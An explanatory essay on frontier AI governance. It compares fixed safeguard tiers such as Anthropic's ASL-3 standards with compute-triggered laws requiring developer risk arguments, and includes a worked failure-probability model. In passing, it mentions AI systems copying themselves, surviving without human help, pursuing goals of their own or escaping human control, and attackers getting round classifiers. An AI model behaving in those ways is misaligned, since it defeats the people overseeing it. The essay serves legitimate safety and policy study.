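# Fixed safeguards for each capability tier, or one trigger and an open risk argument: two designs for governing frontier AI

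## Two ways to decide what safeguards an AI model needs

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can write, program and answer scientific questions. Since 2023 the companies that build such models, and more recently some governments, have written rules to prevent the gravest harms the models might cause: help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. Whoever writes these rules must decide which models need special safeguards and how strong those safeguards must be.

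One way is to define levels of capability in advance and list the safeguards required at each. Anthropic did this with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which it first applied to a model in May 2025. Another way is to pick out models by a simple measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, and leave each developer to choose its own safeguards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. California legislators tried this in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law.

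### Models, tests and safeguards

Developers use capability evaluations, run before or after release, to test what a model can do. In a simple evaluation, testers might ask the model a set of questions about laboratory virology and count the right answers. An uplift study is more expensive but more informative. It compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have, for example, only the internet (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The difference between the two groups' results measures how much the model helps.

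A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to any input, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, explained that a thief who has the weights avoids the expense of training, which for GPT-4 was reportedly $78 million in computing. The thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

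Safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of a deployed model. One example is a classifier, a program that screens questions and answers and blocks those that would help someone grow a pathogen. Security safeguards are meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, for instance by requiring more than one person to approve any access to them.

RAND also supplied a security scale that appears in later policies. RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. From this they defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should withstand.

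| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Storage of weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
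| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Research know-how is worth stealing as well as weights, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the five-level approach to cover it. An employee could give away some of this know-how in a brief conversation.

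### One imagined model under both designs

Suppose a company has just trained a model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and its biologists suspect the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

A ladder is a rule with several tiers separated by capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer's obligations change. One such threshold, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Suppose biologists test a model for this ability. If it has crossed the threshold, it belongs to the tier above, which has a fixed safeguard standard, a set of security and deployment requirements written before any model reached that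 tier. The standard might require classifiers on all conversations, a bounty for outsiders who find ways round them, and security at SL3. Once the company has put these in place, it may release the model without showing that they are enough for that model. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of rule an if-then commitment, because the developer commits to specific measures if a model has a specific capability.

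Under a single trigger, a company can find out whether the rule applies without testing the model. Its engineers calculate how many operations the training took and compare the total with a threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two such thresholds, both proxies for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> for reporting to the government. The imagined model's training exceeds both thresholds.

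The company must then produce a document, which SB 1047 called a safety and security protocol. In it, the developer would set out its own tests and safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. SB 53, a later California law, requires large developers to publish a similar document, called a frontier AI framework, that sets out their own thresholds and mitigations, and to follow it. The company could promise the same classifiers and SL3 security as the imagined ladder, something cheaper, or something better that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Whatever it chooses, it must back the choice with a risk argument, which is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that the risk from the model with those safeguards in place is acceptable.

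So the ladder leans hardest on the biologists' tests, and the single trigger on whoever reads the company's argument.

### Safety cases, and the argument inside a ladder

A risk argument can be a few loose pages. Its most demanding form is the safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has four parts, and their sketch for a present-day model shows what goes into each:

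- The objective is the standard of safety to meet. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The scope fixes the conditions under which the case holds. Here anyone with a free account can use the model online, an AI assistant flags suspicious use to staff, and the case lapses once improvements to the model exceed a stated margin.
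- The argument connects the evidence to the objective. The sketch relies on inability: the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of each of several dangerous capabilities.
- The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on where the dangerous capabilities begin, and reports from outsiders who attacked the system.

Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it is a sound case, even for near-term systems. The one-in-ten-million figure looks especially hard to support with the kinds of tests they list. Usually, the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The process starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

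Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They think AI developers have borrowed the name but too little of the practice. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired, whereas AI developers mostly use safety cases to judge whether a finished model is fit for release. A badly done safety case approves a decision without scrutinising it, which engineers call "paper safety". There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most practitioners believe in them.

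A ladder also depends on a risk argument. Whoever writes one has to believe that models below a threshold are safe enough without the next set of safeguards, that tests will reveal when a model crosses the threshold, and that the listed safeguards will work for every model in the tier, including one that falls just short of the next threshold. Buhl and colleagues argue that showing a company followed its voluntary safety framework is not enough for a safety case, because someone must still justify the thresholds and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Whoever writes a ladder makes that argument once, in advance, for a whole class of models, and may never write it down, though everyone who later uses the ladder relies on it.

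RAND's security levels give some idea of how good such an argument can be. RAND defined each level by an outcome, stopping a particular kind of attacker, and separately listed measures that experts thought would achieve it. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The case for a fixed list is therefore well supported against ordinary criminals, but much less so against the attackers who matter most for the most dangerous models. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about its own policy, in which it now calls specific lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". Feakins and colleagues likewise oppose a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into standards, because a safety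 case is supposed to change along with the system.

But RAND warns that security organisations that define their own requirements can reach wildly different ideas of what robust protection takes. That may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but it is harder to accept when the public bears the loss.

### Four questions to ask of every rule

The two designs differ in who has to know what, and at what moment. Four questions bring this out.

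1. Who decides that a model is covered, or which tier it is in? A ladder calls for a judgement about ability, and the people who make it usually work for the developer. With a single trigger, legislators have made the decision by choosing a number, and an engineer can apply it. The number is still open to dispute. The European and American figures differ by a factor of ten, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a definition of frontier AI by capability, with no computing figure at all, on the ground that the frontier keeps moving.

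2. Who decides which safeguards are enough, and when? The author of a ladder decides, perhaps years before the model exists. Under a single trigger the developer decides, with the model at hand. Buhl and colleagues count this in favour of safety cases, because developers know more than regulators do and because rules are slow to change once they are out of date. Of course, the developer also has the most to gain from a lenient answer.

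3. Who checks? Comparing a company's safeguards with a list is fairly routine, and outsiders can usually read the list. Judging an argument takes expertise and time, the document may be long and partly secret, and Buhl and colleagues expect that inadequate cases will sometimes pass. Under voluntary rules there may be hardly any checking. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers had kept to their own frameworks, and no standard audit.

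4. What happens when the answer is unclear? Under a ladder, the usual doubt is about the tier. A developer can respond with precautionary activation, which means applying a tier's safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has reached the tier; several companies did so in 2025. The doubt can last. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial left the matter ambiguous. Under a single trigger the doubt is about the argument, and the burden of proof becomes decisive. By the convention of safety cases an unconvincing argument means no release. A legislature can equally well let the developer go ahead until an official objects.

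Real rules mix the two designs. Among the company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, NVIDIA's looks like a tiered design because it has five risk scores, but at the top two scores the main requirement is a detailed risk assessment that a senior manager or an independent committee must approve. Amazon sets capability thresholds and will not deploy a model beyond them without "appropriate" mitigations, but it leaves what counts as appropriate almost entirely to later judgement. The cases that follow are Anthropic's ASL-3 standards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the single-trigger laws of California and New York, Anthropic's change of approach in 2026, the mixed rules of Google DeepMind and the European Union, and two older examples from outside AI, biosafety levels in laboratories and safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms.

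## How errors enter each design, with a worked example

Either design fails when a dangerous model goes into use with safeguards too weak for it. The mistakes that cause this differ between the two designs, and a simple probability calculation makes the difference easier to see.

Under a ladder, two things must go right. Tests must place the dangerous model in the right tier (probability *s*), and the safeguards that someone listed earlier for that tier must be adequate (probability *q*). So:

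failure under a ladder = 1 − *sq*

Under a single trigger, the trigger must cover the model (probability *c*). After that there are two chances to get the safeguards right. The developer may choose and argue for safeguards that really are adequate (probability *a*). If it doesn't, a reviewer may catch the flaw and make the developer repair it (probability *r*). A covered model slips through only if the developer is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). So:

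failure under a single trigger = 1 − *c* × (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*))

This is a rough sketch. For instance, it treats every model placed in too low a tier as badly protected, though the lower tier's safeguards might be enough.

### Twenty dangerous models

Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the formulas work. The last column gives the number of extra failures among the 20 if that value fell by 0.1 and the others stayed the same.

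| Term | What has to go right | Invented value | Extra failures if it falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Tests place the model in the right tier | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| *q* | The tier's list of safeguards is adequate | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| *c* | The trigger covers the model | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| *a* | The developer's own choice of safeguards is adequate | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| *r* | A reviewer catches a flawed argument and the developer repairs it | 0.50 | 0.76 |

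Under the ladder, tests put 16 of the 20 dangerous models in the right tier and miss 4. The safeguard list is inadequate for 15% of the 16, or 2.4 models on average, which brings the total to 6.4 failures. Under the single trigger, the rule misses 1 model. Developers choose inadequate safeguards for an average of 7.6 of the other 19, and the reviewer catches half of these errors. The remaining 3.8 bring the total to 4.8 failures.

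Without a reviewer, the single trigger leaves 8.6 models badly protected, more than the ladder does. The two designs tie when *r* is about 0.29, so with these numbers the open argument is the better design only if a reviewer catches at least three flaws in ten.

The invented value of *a* is lower than *q* to allow for developers' interest in a lenient answer. A defender of the open argument could object that it is too low for people who know their models so well. If *a* were 0.85, the same as *q*, even an unreviewed argument would leave only about 3.9 failures. The unreviewed argument does better than the ladder once developers are right about 72% of the time, so the comparison depends a good deal on how much one trusts them.

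### Which mistakes cost most

Nothing else compensates for an error in *s*, *q* or *c*. If the tests miss a dangerous model, even a perfect list for the tier above won't help. By contrast, *a* and *r* can each compensate for errors in the other, so a fall in either adds fewer failures. Without the reviewer, a fall of 0.1 in *a* adds 1.9 failures, more than any change in the table.

At *c* = 0.95, models that the trigger misses account for only 1 of the 4.8 failures. If *c* falls to 0.85, they account for 3, and the total rises to 6.4, the same as the ladder's. Reviewers can't help with the missed models, because their developers never had to write a risk argument. To keep failures low, the trigger has to be wide enough to catch almost every dangerous model. A trigger that was wide enough when legislators wrote it may not stay so if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.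 The laws in California and New York already face the problem of models trained below their compute line.

If legislators set the trigger lower, it would cover more of the 80 harmless models. The developer of each would have to write an argument, and reviewers would have to read it. With the same number of reviewers, *r* would probably fall as *c* rose.

### Applying safeguards when in doubt

A developer using the ladder design can raise *s* through precautionary activation, which means applying the next tier's safeguards when it is unsure whether a model needs them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it first used its ASL-3 standards. Suppose this raises *s* from 0.8 to 0.95 but also raises the false alarm rate among the 80 harmless models from 30% to 70%. Failures fall from 6.4 to about 3.9, and needless activations rise from 24 to 56.

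That is roughly 13 extra needless activations for each failure avoided, which is worthwhile if a failure does more than 13 times as much harm as a needless activation. The choice seems easy when the model might help someone start an epidemic and the safeguards mostly inconvenience a few biologists. It gets harder as the safeguards get more expensive. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the same trade-off in deciding how much risk to accept. The more people worry about harm, relative to lost benefits and the cost of safeguards, the stricter the limits they will set and the more false alarms they will accept.

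Precaution does not lower *q*, however. Of the 3.9 failures that remain, nearly 3 are models in the right tier with inadequate safeguards. Even so, the cautious ladder now has fewer failures than the reviewed argument, which could match it only if the reviewer caught five of every eight flaws.

### Mistakes that come together

Averages don't show how failures cluster. Every developer in a tier works from the same list, so a mistake in the list may affect them all. Suppose *q* = 0.85 means an 85% chance that the list works for every model in the tier and a 15% chance that it works for none. The ladder's average is still 6.4 failures, but the actual number is either 4 or 20.

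If developers write their arguments separately, only a few arguments should fail at a time. This advantage shrinks if three companies make all the dangerous models, or if developers copy one another's reasoning. A reviewer who works only from the developer's test results will also tend to overlook what the developer overlooked. It would therefore be unwise to estimate *r* by planting errors in an argument and counting how many the reviewer finds, because the flaws that matter are those the developer's own experts missed.

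### When a rule gets its content

Lists also go out of date. If attackers find ways around a tier's classifiers and nobody updates the list, *q* falls. Once *q* drops below about 0.71, the ladder does worse than even an unreviewed argument.

Legal scholars have long studied the choice between deciding early and deciding late. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defined the options by their timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards, when a court or an agency applies it to what someone did. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (Confusingly, the fixed safeguard standards of a ladder are rules in this sense.)

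Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. To write a rule, the lawmaker has to find out what level of care is right, whereas under a standard, everyone the law covers has to work that out. People are also more likely to comply when they can look up in advance what the law requires. Rules therefore suit behaviour that many people repeat in much the same form, such as driving, because one investigation by the lawmaker replaces millions of individual ones.

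Unlike driving, frontier AI involves a few companies releasing a few models a year, each different from the last, so an investigation by the lawmaker saves little work and soon goes out of date. This favours a standard. But under a pure standard, no one rules on an act until after it happens, which is a poor arrangement when the act could be catastrophic.

A risk argument written before release falls in between. The legislature requires only that risk be acceptable, and the developer supplies the detail later, but still before anyone can use the model. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), an encyclopedia entry, separates how much detail a law contains from when that detail is supplied. A developer's safety and security protocol can be as detailed as a ladder of fixed safeguards, even though the developer writes it after the law is passed.

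### When firms write their own plans

The formulas also leave out developers' incentives. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied rules that make firms plan for their own hazards, and worked out when a firm will plan honestly. They distinguish three kinds of regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in:

- Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods. A ladder's list of safeguards is mostly of this kind.
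- Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it.
- Management-based regulation requires the firm to identify its hazards, choose measures against them and check that they work. A single trigger followed by a safety protocol belongs here.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strong where the regulator can't easily measure the result and can't prescribe one method because firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. The regulator would have to measure catastrophes, which everyone hopes will never happen. The leading developers may resemble one another at any given time, but their technology changes quickly.

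In their account, the firm decides in two steps. Planning costs the firm an amount *C*, and carrying out the plan is worth *M*, which may be negative. Before it plans, the firm knows only the expected value of *M*. Left alone, it will plan if that expected value exceeds *C*, then carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The expected value is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator forces firms to act on whatever they find, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a hazard that would cost the firm $2 million to fix, with the fix benefiting only the public. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

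An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides how thoroughly to test for dangerous abilities, if a bad result would require it to buy expensive safeguards. This is true under both designs, with weak testing lowering *s* under a ladder and *a* under an open argument. Coglianese and Lazer think the regulator usually has to enforce both planning and implementation, which they consider the most demanding case. The regulator needs to see the firm's data, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the firm follows the plan.

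American food regulators found this difficult. In the late 1990s they began requiring meat and fish processors to analyse their own hazards, pick the points in production where they could control them, and keep records. The US Department of Agriculture already had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, who could judge whether a plant was following its plan but typically lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of these the hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees fish, visited each processor once a year, and about half the time the production line it had picked to inspect was not running.

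Food seems to have become safer anyway. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these comparisons don't control for other causes. If the new rules caused some of the improvement, then making firms plan can raise *a* while *r* stays low. That would be less reassuring for AI, where one very bad failure could outweigh many small improvements.

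Firms may also plan more carefully when they expect a competent reviewer to read the plan. Suppose *a* drops from 0.6 to 0.4 without a reviewer. The single trigger then leaves 12.4 of the 20 dangerous models badly protected instead of 8.6. So review could be considerably more valuable than the number of flaws reviewers catch would suggest.

Reviewing plans in advance is expensive when there are many firms. Canadian regulators approved fish processors' plans in advance, while American regulators, who had less money, looked at plans only during inspections. The US rules on chemical accidents cover more than 25,000 facilities. Frontier AI has so few developers that advance approval looks affordable by comparison, if the regulator can hire people able to judge the arguments. Private auditors could help, but the developer would be their client, and Coglianese and Lazer expect such auditors to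 be somewhat more lenient than government inspectors.

### Who is better placed to judge?

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider the same choice for frontier AI. They recommend that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles, for example that AI systems should be safe and secure. They also recommend that regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build expertise. Over time, they say, the regime should probably rely more on specific rules.

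Several of the stated assumptions behind this advice correspond to terms in the formulas. One is that risks are poorly understood and safety practices are young, so nobody can yet write a good list (low *q*). Another is that developers are best placed to invent safeguards, which should help *a*, but their interests differ from the public's, so *a* needs a check. I would question the assumption about *r* most.

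Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules for it. This is plausible, since finding fault with a plan is often easier than producing one. But the food inspectors also had limited expertise, and they could not assess plans. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer a regime with more rules.

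Rules can also fail, because firms may tick boxes or exploit loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. They also point out that rules and principles lie on a spectrum, and that one regime can be specific about some requirements and general about others.

The case for making regulation more rule-based over time is less clear. US nuclear regulation moved from detailed rules towards principles. Experience helps a regulator write better lists and judge arguments better, so both *q* and *r* should rise. Which design gains more will depend on how fast the technology is still changing.

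### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A reviewer also needs to know how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold sets this limit directly, as a maximum likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on training compute, capability and risk. Compute is easy to measure, even before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to risk. Capability is a better guide, though harder to measure. Risk is what matters, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for frontier AI. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for further safeguards. They say risk thresholds should inform decisions but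 not determine them.

They would use a risk threshold mainly to help decide where to set a capability threshold. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed that limit unless the developer added safeguards. The risk argument behind a ladder built this way would at least be written down, so others could challenge it.

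The estimates would be unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from and the worst outcomes are rare or unprecedented. Other industries also have no agreed limit to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country.

A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company can still lower its risk estimate to get under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by splitting the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each could judge one step, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it, without estimating the total risk.

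Choosing what to compare the risk with is also difficult. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a model adds. If a developer is allowed to assume that its competitors will soon release similar models, it can argue that its own model adds almost no risk. Every other developer can make the same argument, so each may release a model that it would have held back if it were the only developer.

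## Anthropic's ASL-3 standards and their first use in May 2025

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI systems, so a rival's dangerous model could not make Anthropic's own acceptable. The policy is the clearest example of fixed safeguards for each capability tier that an AI company has written. Anthropic rewrote much of it before applying it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

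### The lists of September 2023

The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. A model at that level might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

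Anthropic wrote two lists for ASL-3. The security measures had to be in place before it trained such a model, and the deployment measures before anyone used one, including its own staff. Some items were quite concrete:

- Anthropic or its customers would keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.
- Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces and could not download them.
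- Company devices would run only approved software.
- World-class experts would spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic, trying to get seriously useful help from the protected model, and would have to fail.

Anthropic also set numerical thresholds for its autonomy tests. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the ASL-3 trigger if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic had not yet set a pass mark for biological weapons and was still developing tests with outside experts.

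Models improve between tests, so Anthropic wanted a safety margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts better training methods. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the trigger would then be tested again at four times the effective compute, before it reached the dangerous level.

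If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to stop training. If closer study showed that the tests had been too cautious, it would write new ones and resume training. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI.

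Anthropic left the upper levels undefined because it expected any early definition to become outdated. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and called this approach "building the airplane while flying it".

### From lists to outcomes

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Its staff had replaced the sample autonomy tasks with ones they thought better, though the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to give the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models much less safe. It concluded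 that it needed better tracking of compliance and a more flexible policy.

The flexibility came in version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests. From then on it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The case has four parts:

- Anthropic maps the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm, and argues that it has overlooked none that matters.
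- Its tests give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
- Its testers try as hard as a realistic attacker would, on a version of the model without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or get round the safeguards.
- Its staff forecast whether the results will improve before the next round of tests.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case succeeds. If it fails, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which made precautionary activation mandatory.

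Anthropic explained that a fixed test may miss a new danger or trigger far too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but a model's tier now depended on an argument, and on whether two executives would recognise a weak argument for a model they hoped to release.

Anthropic also replaced most of its specific controls with statements of what the safeguards must achieve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied to Opus 4, calls for "any necessary retention of logs" instead of the first policy's 30-day rule. The first policy also required many dozens of hours of expert attack, while version 2.2 notes that Anthropic will not fix the hours, the level of access or the pass mark. Schuett and colleagues recommend that rules become more specific with experience, but after a year of experience Anthropic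 made its rules less specific.

Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a higher threshold for weapons and split the threshold for AI research in two. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards it requires |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
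| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, plus a case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably a similar case |

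Only the last of these thresholds, AI R&D-5, includes a number. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of about 3. Together these multiply to roughly 35 a year. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such progress took only one, a rise of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000-fold. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep studying the risk.

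In the same version, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before it built models at the level below. It said that thresholds do not naturally fall into groups, and that it would instead review all the thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

By May 2025 the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. This was a limited form of an excuse that the first version had ruled out. The justification was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the total risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

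### What the two standards required

The deployment standard required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Seven criteria spelled out what this meant, and several relied on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What remained a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | Which threats are likely enough to matter |
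| Defence in depth | Build several layers, so that one catches what another misses | How many layers, and how good |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Hours, access and pass mark |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it will find and fix breaches before they help an attacker much | How fast is fast enough |
| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that risk is in the accepted range | What range to accept |
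| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving vetted users a less restricted model, with other controls to make up for it | Whom to trust, and which controls are equivalent |
| Third-party environments | Document how the model meets the other criteria on partners' systems | Little beyond the judgements above |

Overall, the security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees (with exceptions) and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to invent new attacks. Anthropic excluded these groups because further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. The first policy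 had been somewhat more demanding, since it aimed to make theft significantly expensive even for states.

Anthropic had to meet four criteria. First, it had to work out which attacks threatened which assets. Second, it had to follow recognised security frameworks when controlling access, securing its software and hardware supply, watching for intruders and staffing its security team. Third, it had to plan independent audits and test attacks by well-known experts. Fourth, it had to document how partners' systems would meet the same requirements.

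An inspector could check few of the required ASL-3 safeguards against a simple list. The only number among them was an expectation that "roughly 5-10%" of employees would work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic had mainly fixed the procedure. It had to repeat full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, received the reports. The safeguards had to be reapproved at least once a year. If Anthropic could not meet a standard, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights.

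A fixed procedure makes some decisions easy. In the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic settles in a few lines whether Claude Opus 4.1 needed new threshold tests. The policy required none because the model was less than a fourfold step beyond Opus 4 and six months of improvements had not built up. Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway.

### Why Anthropic could not rule the threshold out

Anthropic began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that might need them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier in 2025, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold that ASL-2 protections were sufficient, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next frontier model stronger protections even if the need for them had not been shown. It wanted the safeguards ready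 early and expected to learn from using them.

That model was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

To test for CBRN-3, Anthropic in principle compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attackers have funding and up to a year, but start with no special expertise. Anthropic conceded that this comparison is difficult in practice, and that it was unsure exactly where to put the threshold. Nobody can ethically run the full experiment, so Anthropic's testers used substitutes. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covers long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions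 about biological weapons, short computational biology tasks, attacks by expert red-teamers and an uplift trial.

The trial came closest to the threshold itself. Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms and put them in groups of eight to ten. Each person had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. These details come from the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies and lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

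The trial could overstate the danger, because a person who writes a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. It could also understate the danger, because two days is much less than the year that CBRN-3 allows an attacker.

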